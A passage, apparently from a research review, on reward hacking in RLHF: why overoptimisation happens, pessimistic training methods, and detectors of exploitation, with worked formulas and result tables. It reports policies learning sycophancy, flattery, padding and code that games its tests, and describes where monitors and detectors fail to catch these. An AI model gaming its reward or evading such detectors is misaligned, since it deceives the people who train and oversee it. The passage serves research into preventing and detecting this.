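| 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.001 | 5.0 |

With the heavy tail, 1/t³, the divergence shrinks towards zero as the exploit becomes rarer and more extreme. In the last row, only one answer in 20,000 is an exploit, so someone who read a thousand answers would probably not see one. Monitoring the KL divergence would not reveal it either. With the exponential tail, extreme scores are so rare to begin with that the same gain always requires a divergence of about 5.

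If true quality is light-tailed, a policy with a tiny KL divergence from the starting policy can't have much higher quality, however high its score. This holds even if the score's errors are not independent of quality.

Kwa and colleagues also prove a more reassuring result under stronger assumptions. If error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the optimal policy's quality without limit. This can fail if error depends on quality. Suppose quality is normally distributed, and the preference model makes errors only on answers within one standard deviation of the average. Its errors on those answers average zero but have twice the standard deviation of quality. The highest scores then go almost entirely to those answers, so even the strictest selection by score can't raise quality more than one standard deviation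 above the average.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open preference models to see whether their scores have heavy tails. The scores from one, a 7-billion-parameter model, looked roughly normally distributed across 16,000 answers from a Llama chatbot. The researchers also searched for strings of tokens with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring string they found scored about 1.9 points above the chatbot's average, but the chatbot was so unlikely to produce it that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chatbot and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

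The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings, so an extreme exploit could still exist. Even if it does, the theorem shows only that a bad policy is available, and training might never reach it. This kind of failure is impossible if the preference model has a fixed maximum score. Heavy tails are therefore probably not the main cause of the overoptimisation researchers have observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect instead that error and quality are not independent, because the answers that preference models overrate most tend to be bad ones.

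### What pessimism can guarantee

Sampling noise can also mislead training close to the starting policy. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, give an example in which the comparisons cover a good answer well but include a bad one only once. If the good answer is one point better, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the bad one a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, DPO learns to favour the bad answer from that single label.

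They prove that, for datasets of any size, there are cases like this in which DPO and several related methods have at least a 10% chance of producing a policy that falls more than 0.15 short of the best available one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of these methods penalise distance from the starting policy, but the penalty does not prevent the failure.

Pessimism deals with this problem by giving each answer a deliberately low score. Let r be the reward that determines the raters' choices, and let r⁻ be an estimate that is never higher than r. If the system picks the answer a with the highest r⁻, and b is the answer that is actually best, then

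r(a) ≥ r⁻(a) ≥ r⁻(b)

The chosen answer is therefore at least as good as the low estimate for b. The system can lose at most the amount by which it underestimated b. With ordinary scores, it can also lose the amount by which it overestimated a, which could be large for any answer that nobody has compared.

This is why pessimism needs much less data. The comparisons have to cover good answers well enough to estimate them closely, but they needn't cover every bad answer that training might try. Barla and colleagues measure coverage of a good policy π by

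C = Σ π(y)² / π_data(y)

averaged over prompts, where π_data(y) is the probability that an answer in the comparisons is y. Suppose there are three possible answers, which make up 4%, 93% and 3% of the data. For a policy that always gives the second answer, C is 1/0.93, or about 1.1. For one that always gives the third, it is 1/0.03, or about 33. The guarantee for a pessimistic method depends on C for the good policy it is competing with. The guarantee for ordinary DPO depends on the worst C of any policy, even one that nobody would want.

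Barla and colleagues prove a bound on how far their method can fall short of a well-covered policy. The bound is roughly proportional to √(C/N), where N is the number of comparisons. The proof treats every prompt and answer separately, and the bound also grows with the number of possible answers. For a real language model, the bound is far too large to be a useful estimate, but it does show what kind of data matters.

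They also show why distance from the starting policy can be a poor measure of uncertainty. In a simulation with the proportions above, the second answer was the best, but the starting policy produced it only 0.025% of the time. A method that strongly penalized leaving the starting policy treated this answer as uncertain and chose a worse one, even though most of the data were about it. The pessimistic method relied on the comparisons and found the best answer.

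### How much to subtract

The ensemble rules in the previous section offered several ways to lower an uncertain score. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive most of them from one formula. They replace the single score with a probability distribution, p, over the scores an answer might deserve. They then imagine an adversary who can swap p for a less favourable distribution, Q, but pays a price of β · KL(Q ‖ p) for doing so. The answer's robust score is the lowest value the adversary can achieve for the average score under Q plus this price. It works out as

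robust score = −β · log E[e^(−r/β)]

where the average E is over p. When β is very large, the adversary can change almost nothing and the robust score is the mean. When β is close to zero, it is the lowest score that p allows, which for an ensemble is the minimum. If p is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, the formula reduces to

robust score = m − v / (2β)

With β = 1, the robust score is the mean minus half the variance. Suppose answer A has a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 4, while answer B has a mean of 2.0 and a variance of 0.25. A's robust score is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, and B's is 2.0 − 0.125 = 1.875, so B scores higher despite its lower mean.

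If the two distributions are correct and independent, A is better about 60% of the time, and choosing B gives up half a point of quality on average. Hahami and colleagues also derive a version without an adversary, in which uncertainty raises the score, so A would get 4.5 and B only 2.125. The case for B depends on suspecting that the distributions are wrong in A's favour. That suspicion is reasonable in RLHF, because answers with uncertain scores are more likely to be overrated.

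In this formula, β sets the strength of the pessimism. Hahami and colleagues give it the same value as the weight of the KL penalty for simplicity, but they note that developers can set the two separately. Using the same value has a large effect when the KL penalty is weak. With β = 0.1, the rule subtracts five times the variance, so A's score falls to −17.5 and B's to 0.75.

The normal formula can also penalise an answer too heavily when the scores are skewed. In the earlier ensemble example, five models scored an answer 3.0, −0.5, 0.2, −0.3 and 0.1. With β = 1, the exact formula gives 0.05. The normal formula, using the unbiased sample variance, gives −0.52, which is lower than any of the five scores. The variance is large mainly because one model scored the answer much higher than the others did, and the normal formula penalises that as heavily as an equally extreme low score.

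Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal formula for small ensembles, because finer details of the distribution are hard to estimate from a few scores. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five models. Their paper contains no experiments, and they stress that the robust score is only as informative as the uncertainty estimate it uses.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

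Three methods from 2026 obtain that estimate in different ways. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) makes best-of-n sampling more cautious by measuring how unfamiliar each answer is. It trains a second, usually smaller, network to predict the numbers that the preference model uses internally to represent ordinary answers from the policy. The network predicts these numbers well for familiar kinds of answer and less well for strange ones. The system multiplies the network's squared error by a chosen weight, subtracts the result from the preference model's score, and picks the answer with the highest adjusted score.

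They tested this on tasks with known solutions, so they could check whether the chosen answer was correct. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote 512 answers to each question. The second network was trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, but they also tested it on harder maths problems (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard).

| Rule for choosing one of 512 answers | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
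|---|---|---|---|
| Highest preference score | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Highest score after the penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Smallest penalty, ignoring the score | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the preference model alone reached 79.3% and then declined as it had more answers to choose from. The penalty prevented most of that decline. But the preference model seems to have contributed little, since picking the most familiar answer (the last row of the table) did almost as well as the combined rule on GSM8K and better on the two harder tasks. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the answers this preference model scored highest were often bad, but weaker evidence that pessimism can extract useful information from a flawed score.

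In one example, a long, confident solution to a laundry problem relied on a misread quantity and lacked the required format for the final answer. The preference model ranked it near the top of 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved it almost to the bottom. Yu and colleagues think the missing format probably made it look unfamiliar. The penalty might not have caught a wrong solution in the usual format.

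Larger versions of the second network predicted the preference model's scores with about half the error of smaller ones but chose slightly fewer correct answers. Yu and colleagues explain that a network that predicts scores well even for unusual answers can no longer be used to tell those answers apart from ordinary ones.

### Keeping what several policies agree on

Barla and colleagues apply pessimism to DPO, which has no separate preference model whose score they could lower. Their method, PEPO, trains several policies and trusts only what they agree on:

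1. Split the comparisons into separate parts of equal size.
2. Train one policy on each part, using low-rank adapters on a shared model. The loss is the DPO loss with a small constant added to the gap between the two answers, so that each policy learns slightly weaker preferences.
3. Give each possible answer the lowest probability that any of the policies assigns to it, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one.

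Suppose one policy gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 40%, 10% and 50%, while another gives them 55%, 44% and 1%. Taking the lower probability for each answer gives 40%, 10% and 1%, which rescale to 78%, 20% and 2%. The first policy gave C the highest probability, perhaps because of a few unlucky labels in C's part of the data, but combining the two policies almost eliminates it.

Nobody can list all the possible answers to a real prompt, so the system has to sample. It draws an answer from one policy, and the chance of accepting it is the lowest probability any policy gives that answer, divided by the probability given by the policy it was drawn from. In the example, the system would accept about half of its draws. In practice, the policies became less alike during training and the acceptance rate fell towards zero. Generating and judging one set of answers took about 80 hours on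 a single processor. Barla and colleagues therefore applied the rule to each token instead of the whole answer in most of their experiments, which cut the time to about an hour and a quarter. They show that this faster version is even more pessimistic.

They trained on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers scored by GPT-4. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model compare the trained policies' answers with the starting model's on 805 prompts. PEPO won 76.1% of these comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy and 87.2% with a Mistral policy. The better of two earlier conservative versions of DPO won 70.7% and 82.8%. These figures come from each method's best point in training, chosen by the same Llama judge. Ordinary DPO improved for a few passes through the data and then declined, whereas PEPO's win rate levelled off. Splitting the data into more parts than necessary made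 some of the policies worse, since each part was smaller.

Barla and colleagues also tested the common safeguard of stopping training when the loss on held-out comparisons is lowest. For ordinary DPO, this selected a poor version of the policy, because the win rate was often higher when the held-out loss was higher. Early stopping could have avoided much of the decline, but the held-out loss did not show when to stop.

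### Discounting verdicts that flip easily

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from a common kind of reinforcement learning in which the policy writes several answers to a prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score to get that answer's advantage. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. An error in the scores that changes the sign of the advantage therefore pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

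Their method, SignCert-PO, estimates how easily each sign could change. The last layer of the preference model multiplies an answer's internal representation, h, by a list of weights, w. The smallest change in w that would flip the sign of an advantage A is

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

where h̄ is the average representation of the group and the denominator is the answer's distance from it. Training then replaces A with

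A · (1 − ε/Δ)

where ε sets the strength of the caution. Suppose ε is 0.15. An answer with an advantage of 1 that lies 10 units from the group's average has a Δ of 0.1, so its advantage becomes −0.5 and training discourages it. An answer with an advantage of only 0.5 that lies 2 units away has a Δ of 0.25. Its advantage shrinks to 0.2, but training still encourages it. The method needs no extra preference models and adds almost nothing to the training time.

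The main experiments repeated the gold-model design with summaries of Reddit posts. A Skywork preference model with 8 billion parameters labelled the training comparisons and also judged how often the trained policy's summaries beat human-written ones. The researchers then had Gemma 3, a Google model not used in the training, judge the same policies.

| Training method (policy with 1 billion parameters) | Win rate, Skywork judge | Win rate, Gemma judge |
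|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 21.0% | 13.3% |
| Three preference models, with a penalty for disagreement | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| BSPO, which discourages answers unlike those in the data | 40.4% | 21.9% |
| AdvPO, which uses a pessimistic score from one preference model | 47.0% | 25.1% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 43.7% |

The order is the same under both judges, so the advantage of SignCert-PO is probably not just a quirk of the Skywork model. But no humans judged the summaries. The ensemble's poor result conflicts with the encouraging results of Coste and colleagues, and using larger preference models in the ensemble did not improve it.

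The 39-point lead over ordinary training comes mostly from how the runs ended. At its best point, ordinary training reached 55.8%, while SignCert-PO reached 62.1%. A developer who stopped ordinary training at that point could have had most of the benefit without the new method, but identifying the point required the gold model. Ono and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its gold win rate on the same prompts they used for evaluation, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

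The benefit also varied with the model. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, SignCert-PO won 66.0% of comparisons, about the same as ordinary training (66.9%) and well behind BSPO (78.3%). With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy, it won 91.2%, against 89.9% for ordinary training. SignCert-PO did not replace the KL penalty, since both it and ordinary training collapsed when the penalty was very weak.

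### Errors that look certain

All of these methods need some sign that a score is unreliable. They struggle most when the preference model is confidently wrong because its training data contain many examples of the same error. Suppose raters often preferred flattering answers. The preference model might give a flattering answer a mean score of 2.5 with a variance of 0.1, and a candid one a mean of 2.0 with a variance of 0.25. Subtracting half the variance gives 2.45 and 1.875. This penalty widens the flattering answer's lead from 0.5 to 0.575, because the data contain more evidence about flattery than about candour.

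The coverage guarantee doesn't help either, because it ensures good results only as measured by the reward that determined the raters' choices. If raters like flattery, that reward is higher for flattering responses.

PEPO fails in the same way if raters favor flattery in every part of the data. If its policies give the flattering answer probabilities of 70% and 75%, the lowest value is still 70%. Splitting the comparisons protects against accidents that affect one part, but a habit shared by most raters will appear in every part.

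In SignCert-PO, an answer's advantage is w multiplied by h − h̄, so Δ equals the length of w times the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between w and h − h̄. Δ is largest for answers that differ from the group in exactly the direction that the preference model rewards. If the model has learned to reward flattery strongly, an answer that differs from the others only by being more flattering will have one of the most secure signs in the group. Δ is computed from a single preference model, so it provides no independent evidence that flattery is a spurious feature.

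Measures of familiarity can do better, because they don't depend on how confident the preference model is. Yu and colleagues' penalty rejected the long wrong solution about laundry, despite its high score, because the solution was unlike the policy's usual answers. The same penalty would reject flattery if the policy rarely flattered anyone, but not if flattery was already common.

The KL penalty has a similar advantage because it limits how fast any trait can spread, even one that the preference model confidently rewards. In the earlier example where every flattering answer scored one point higher, a stronger penalty made flattery spread much less, but no penalty could have made it rarer than it was before training.

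The experiments provide little evidence on this hard case. In the tests of PEPO and SignCert-PO, other models both provided the labels and judged the results, so a preference that those models shared would have counted as quality. Only the tests of best-of-n sampling used correct answers as the standard, and they covered maths and reasoning problems, where flattery has little effect.

### Improvements that caution blocks

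A rule that rejects doubtful answers will also reject some good ones. Yu and colleagues' second network classes a correct but unusual proof as unfamiliar, just as it does an exploit. They similarly criticise methods that keep the whole distribution of chosen answers close to the starting policy. These methods penalise unusual answers even when the preference model is unlikely to be wrong about them, so they gain less from additional samples.

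Pessimism can even discard something the starting policy already did well. Rashidinejad and Tian describe a starting policy that rightly favours an answer that hardly appears in the comparisons. If that answer loses its only comparison by chance, DPO and related methods, including those that penalise distance from the starting policy, make it much less likely. Standard pessimism does not prevent this, because it is guaranteed only to match policies that the data cover well, and it gives rarely compared answers low scores by design.

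Their remedy is to adjust the labels of rarely compared pairs during training until those pairs no longer change the policy, which preserves the starting policy's behaviour where data are sparse. They combine this with a pessimistic objective that learns from the pairs with plenty of data. The combination is a compromise, because relying more on the starting policy preserves its faults, while relying more on the comparisons makes the trained policy more vulnerable to labels that are misleading by chance.

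Developers therefore have to choose how cautious to be, often without the gold models and judges used to make this choice in the experiments. They can't rely on the proxy score instead, because more caution usually lowers that score whether the method is blocking exploits or real improvements.

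## Methods that try to detect exploitation directly

A detector is meant to identify which answers are hacks, whereas ensembles and conservative objectives only reduce the reward for doubtful answers. Developers could use a detector to stop training when hacking begins, withhold reward from suspicious answers, or choose which answers people should check.

To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are hacks. They can ask people, ask an AI judge, or plant a flaw and check whether the detector finds it. The choice matters because a detector that agrees with an AI judge may miss the same hacks the judge misses, and one that finds a planted flaw may still miss flaws nobody has thought of.

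Four measures describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of hacks it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate answers it flags. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hacks. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen hack than to a randomly chosen legitimate answer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

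### Reading the preference model's internal states

A preference model can give two answers the same score even if its internal representations of them are very different, so examining those representations may reveal differences that are missing from the score.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, redesigned the preference model to make such differences easier to see. Their model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a list of numbers, s, before scoring it. Its training objective is

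maximise I(s; choice) − β · I(answer; s | choice)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, and β sets the strength of the compression. The first term encourages s to predict the raters' choices. The second discourages it from carrying anything else about the answer, so a trait that doesn't help to predict choices should mostly disappear.

The detector then looks for outliers:

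1. Run the starting policy's answers through InfoRM, and calculate the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of their lists.
2. For each answer from the trained policy, calculate its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean, d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).
3. Calculate the probability that an ordinary answer would lie at least that far out. If the starting policy's lists are normally distributed, d² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives this probability.
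4. Flag the answer if the probability is below 1%. The share of flagged answers measures how severe the hacking is.

This distance accounts for how much each number normally varies. Suppose s has two numbers, which vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An answer that differs from the mean by 2 on the first number has a d² of 4 and a probability of 14%, so it passes. An answer that differs by only 0.5 on the second has a d² of 25 and a probability of about 4 in a million.

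Miao and colleagues tested the method with four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. The trained policy's answers that GPT-4 classed as hacks lay far from the starting policy's answers, while its other answers stayed close to them. The share of outliers was low early in training and then rose sharply. In an ordinary preference model, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacks, so the compression seems important.

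GPT-4 checked responses against a list of known faults: excessive caution, answers that miss the point, and wordy or repetitive text. The results therefore show that familiar hacks appear as outliers in InfoRM, but an unfamiliar one might not. A policy that found a new and better way to answer could also produce outliers, whereas a fault that the starting policy already had would not. If raters like flattery, then flattery helps predict their choices, so InfoRM's compression is unlikely to remove it.

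The same distance can serve as a penalty during training. In a comparison of two Llama 2 policies, one trained with this penalty and the other with a KL penalty, GPT-4 rated the first policy's answers better on 57% of helpfulness prompts and the second's better on 13%. On harmlessness prompts, the figures were 30% and 24%.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train an "auditor", a small neural network that uses the internal states of an ordinary preference model to estimate the probability, A, that an answer is genuine. Its examples of genuine answers are ones that raters preferred and that also did well on a separate measure of the task. Its examples of hacks come from a second policy, which learns to score highly with the preference model while evading the auditor. The auditor keeps learning from the answers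 that get past it.

Some of the second policy's high-scoring answers may simply be good, so Beigi and colleagues need a rule for choosing which to treat as hacks. For each prompt, the comparisons supply an answer that raters preferred and one they rejected. The rule is

suspicion = (1 − C) · G

where G is the amount by which the new answer outscores the preferred one, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. C compares two directions in the preference model's internal representation, one from the rejected answer to the preferred answer and the other from the rejected answer to the new one. It is the cosine of the angle between them, so it equals 1 if they match.

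Suppose the rejected, preferred and new answers score 1, 2 and 4, so G is 2. If C is 0.9, the new answer has improved in much the same way as the preferred one, and its suspicion value is 0.2. If C is 0.2, the new answer has gained its score in some other way, and its suspicion value is 1.6.

The auditor's AUROC averaged 0.82 across sycophancy, excessive length and code that games its tests. When Beigi and colleagues chose the examples of hacks at random instead, the average was only 0.58. An auditor trained on sycophancy could also detect excessive length, and vice versa, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from code was much weaker, at 0.55 to 0.62, so an auditor may be of little use against hacks unlike those it was trained on.

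Beigi and colleagues also report much lower error rates, with the auditor misclassifying 4% to 9% of legitimate answers and of hacks. Those rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.85, so they can't come from the same set of answers as the average AUROC of 0.82, which is the safer guide to the auditor's performance.

During RLHF, the method multiplies each answer's score by A^γ, where γ sets the severity of the penalty. With γ = 2, an answer with an A of 0.89 keeps 79% of its score, while one with an A of 0.21 keeps only 4%. The scores must be positive, because shrinking a score of −2 towards zero would raise the suspicious answer's score.

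| Llama 3.1 policy with 8 billion parameters | Sycophancy rate | Helpfulness score | Summary length (tokens) | Code that games the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
| Ensemble of preference models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% |
| Preference model retrained on the second policy's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% |
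| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

The auditor removed most of the sycophancy that ordinary RLHF had added, with almost no loss of helpfulness. The sycophancy test is good evidence because it checks whether a model keeps a correct answer when the user disagrees. For code, GPT-4 classified which programs were gaming the tests.

Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that flaws in the preference data may need other methods. If raters consistently preferred flattering answers, for example, an even more flattering one would move in the direction they favoured. Under the rule for choosing hacks, its C would be close to 1 and its suspicion close to zero.

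### Changing an answer and scoring it again

A developer who cannot read an evaluator's internal states can still observe how its scores respond to small changes. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, check whether an answer's score depends more on its format or on its content:

1. Make five versions of the answer with the same content in a different format, for instance by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings. The length must stay within 5%.
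2. Make five versions with the same format but altered content, by paraphrasing the answer or extracting its key information.
3. Score every version, and calculate the average drop in score for each set, F for format and C for content.
4. Flag the answer if F / (F + C) is above 0.6.

If an answer loses 0.6 points when its format changes and 0.2 when its content changes, the ratio of the format loss to the total loss is 0.75, and the test flags the answer. An answer that loses 0.1 and 0.3 has a ratio of 0.25 and passes.

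The ratio is hard to interpret when a change raises the score. In one of Akter and colleagues' examples, F was 0.31 and C was −0.12, which gives a ratio of about 1.6, although they say it must lie between 0 and 1. Paraphrasing is also an odd way to change content, since a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. A small C may show only that the paraphrase was faithful.

The method was tested on Llama 3 policies trained for four tasks, including summarising and answering questions with citations. GPT-4 or a Llama model judged the answers, so the results concern AI judges and not preference models trained on human comparisons. However, three human raters labelled each of 1,200 cases.

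The full system combines the stress test with a check for invalid reasoning, and also tracks how well the judge's scores correlate with human ratings. Its precision was 74.2% and its recall 78.6%, although other tables in the paper give overall figures of 71.7% and 75.2%. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.734, compared with 0.687 for disagreement between several preference models.

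Its warnings came a median of three checkpoints (saved versions of the policy) before people noticed a decline. When a warning triggered a format penalty or a change of judge, the trained policy's win rate with human raters was 60.4%, up from 52.1%.

The stress test alone misses most hacks that don't depend on format. Akter and colleagues built 150 examples of each of three kinds, and the test caught 11.7% of sycophantic answers, 14.2% of confident falsehoods and 18.3% of invented citations. The tracker caught 67% to 71% of them because the judge rated them higher than people did. The tracker would therefore miss an invented citation that people also believed.

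### When hacks are rare

Precision depends on how common hacks are. If a share p of answers are hacks, R is the detector's recall and F is now its false positive rate, then

precision = p · R / (p · R + (1 − p) · F)

In Akter and colleagues' benchmark, 17.1% of cases were hacks, and they report a false positive rate of 6.2% for the detector. If hacks made up only 1% of a policy's answers, then out of 10,000 answers the detector would catch 79 of the 100 hacks but also flag about 614 of the 9,900 legitimate answers. Its precision, the share of flagged answers that are hacks, would fall from 74% to about 11%.

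The published precision is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the benchmark's cases were hacks. If half the cases had been hacks, the same precision and recall would have implied a false positive rate of 27%. With that false positive rate and the same recall, precision would be about 3% when hacks made up 1% of answers.

Developers can make the detector stricter. When Akter and colleagues required closer agreement in meaning between the original answer and its altered versions, the false positive rate fell to 3.1% and recall fell to 71.3%. If 1% of all answers were hacks, still only 19% of flagged answers would be hacks. Raising that share to half at the original recall would require a false positive rate of about 0.8%.

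A detector this noisy can still show that a policy has changed. If none of the answers are hacks, it flags 6.2% of them, and if 10% are, it flags 13.4%. Roughly 100 answers are usually enough to detect that increase, but if only 1% are hacks, it takes about 9,000. The false positive rate may also change as the policy learns to write differently. It was 18.3% for answers whose reformatted versions failed the check on meaning, so the detector could also flag more answers because the policy is writing more that are hard to reformat.

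### Putting the exploit into words

The stress test checks format because its designers already suspected it. OpenAI could trace its models' mentions of goblins because staff already had a word to search for. Other methods are meant to identify suspicious traits without researchers having to guess them first.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain a preference model's scores. The explainer reads a prompt and two answers, and proposes traits that may have earned one answer its higher score. A second language model then adds each trait to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if the preference model's score rises for the answer that gained the trait and falls for the one that lost it. The paper then uses DPO to train the explainer to prefer explanations that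 pass over those that fail.

For one preference model, 48.4% of the trained explainer's proposals passed in both directions, compared with 32.3% before the DPO stage and 35.6% for GPT-4o. More than half of its proposals still failed, so developers should treat each one as a hypothesis to test.

The method produced six candidate biases from just 50 pairs of answers scored by a 7-billion-parameter preference model: padding, polished language, repeating the user's details, adding related topics, decisive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. These are more specific than "length" or "confidence", and nobody had to list them in advance.

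He and colleagues then added these traits to rejected answers and retrained the preference model on the resulting comparisons. Its accuracy on a benchmark of reward hacks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. But training on the same number of ordinary comparisons raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain came from more data. Accuracy on a general test fell slightly, from 63.5% to 62.2%.

The editing test gives good evidence that the preference model rewards a trait if the edits change nothing else, but it can't show that rewarding the trait is a mistake. An AI model helped select the traits treated as having little to do with quality, and some of its choices are debatable. A precise statement of uncertainty is useful when justified, and Fein and colleagues found that several preference models penalise expressions of doubt too much.

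*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) looks for exploits by changing a policy's written instructions instead of its parameters. A strong language model reads a batch of the policy's answers and their rewards, then rewrites the instructions to earn higher rewards. If the new instructions raise the average reward, they join a pool of candidates for further revision. After many rounds, the best instructions often describe the exploit in plain language.

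They tested this in three settings where they knew the exploit in advance:

- Half of a set of multiple-choice questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the reward favoured following the hint.
- Simulated users asked about delusional ideas. The reward favoured agreement if the user trusted AI and sensible answers if the user was sceptical.
- The policy had to link words into a chain and criticise its own links. An AI grader read the criticism, so an honest answer could earn less.

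For comparison, they trained the same 30-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning and examined the reasoning it wrote before answering. Among policies that hacked often, the optimised instructions mentioned the exploit more consistently than the written reasoning did. An AI judge decided what counted as a mention, and similar judges identified the hacks. The judges agreed with two human annotators on 88% of labels, close to the 93% agreement between the annotators.

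This approach has an advantage when the raters are wrong. An instruction to agree with trusting users looks bad to a developer who reads it, even if those users would rate every resulting answer highly. The instruction shows the developer a pattern across many answers, whereas a rater sees only one answer at a time. When an AI model removed instructions like this, hacking fell and the true reward rose, but Biddulph and Carroll had told the model which exploit to remove.

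The method can miss exploits that reinforcement learning finds. In two of the three settings, no set of instructions earned as much reward as the policy trained with reinforcement learning. The instructions may also omit a fault the policy already has, because asking for it would not raise the reward. The models writing the instructions seemed to avoid suggesting hacks, so Biddulph and Carroll explicitly asked for hacks in most of the experiments. Their results suggest that even without this request, the instructions revealed exploits more reliably than the written reasoning did.

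However, reinforcement learning needed about 20 to 160 times as many answers from the policy as prompt optimisation did, so developers could use prompt optimisation to look for exploits before they start training.

### Asking a language model to read the transcript

The simplest detector is a language model prompted to judge whether an answer is a hack. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 public datasets to measure how well this works. Its main test used 5,021 transcripts from six of the datasets. Each detector read the task and the response, then estimated the probability of reward hacking. None had been specially trained to detect hacks.

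| Detector | AUROC | False positive rate | Accuracy on long tool-use transcripts | Accuracy on other transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

The best detectors were cheap models and did very well overall, but the four strongest in the table were 11 to 16 points less accurate on long transcripts in which a model used tools. Their recall, the share of hacks they caught, was 25 to 28 points lower. These transcripts also differed from the others in several other ways, including subject and source of labels, so length may not be the cause.

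Even these false positive rates would be a problem if hacks were rare. Gemini's accuracy of 93.4% implies that it caught about 89% of the hacks, assuming that about half the transcripts were hacks. If only 1% were hacks and its error rates stayed the same, only about 29% of the transcripts it flagged would be hacks.

The test also differs from ordinary RLHF because many of its tasks state how the response will be scored, or show the tests that a program must pass, so the detector has information about what a response could exploit. A conversation with a chatbot contains no such description of what the preference model rewards. The main test omits sycophancy, perhaps the most important hack for a preference model. Quan and colleagues kept each dataset's own labels, which came from human review, AI judges or fixed rules, so some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels.

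Training a detector on examples helped mainly with similar examples. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on five of the six datasets and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each dataset. The average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but the AUROC on one dataset fell by 0.14.

The detector's limits were clearer when it was tested on a different format. Training it on open-ended transcripts raised its AUROC on other open-ended transcripts from 0.783 to 0.997, but lowered it on multiple-choice questions, which include tests of sycophancy, from 0.587 to 0.445. Testing only on open-ended transcripts would have made the detector look almost perfect.

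### Planted flaws and flaws that arise in training

Planting a bias in the reward gives researchers a reliable label for exploitation. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in training where an AI judge scores answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. One judge scored each answer normally. Another checked for a chosen trait, such as self-praise or a particular word, and added 0.5 to the reward if it was present. The researchers trained the policy on the total but tracked the two parts separately.

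They planted four biases, one at a time, in instruction-following and health-advice tasks. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight settings. They dated the start of exploitation to the first training step at which both the bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the trait passed set thresholds. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result.

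The onset of exploitation ranged from step 68 to step 478. Within each kind of task, the policy exploited a bias sooner if the trait it favored had tended to accompany good answers early in training. This pattern rests on only six runs, but it is plausible because training that rewards good answers also reinforces the traits that accompany them. It also makes exploitation harder to detect, since the traits that spread first may be the ones that look most like progress.

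Another AI judge did not always detect the damage. On a test of instruction following, a policy trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 23.7%, compared with 33.3% for one trained without the bonus. But the self-praising policy scored higher, 10.5 against 8.5, on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers.

When researchers know when reward hacking begins, they can check whether a detector catches it in time. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that reads training logs to look for that onset. In ordinary training, though, developers can't separate the reward into a sound part and a biased part, since they would remove the biased part if they could.

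Methods that catch planted flaws may also miss those that arise naturally in training. The probe of internal activations did little better than chance on Wen, Zhong and colleagues' RLHF-trained policy, but it had an AUROC of 0.993 on a model deliberately trained to produce flawed output. That training may have given the model a clear internal signal of when to produce a flaw, which RLHF did not require.

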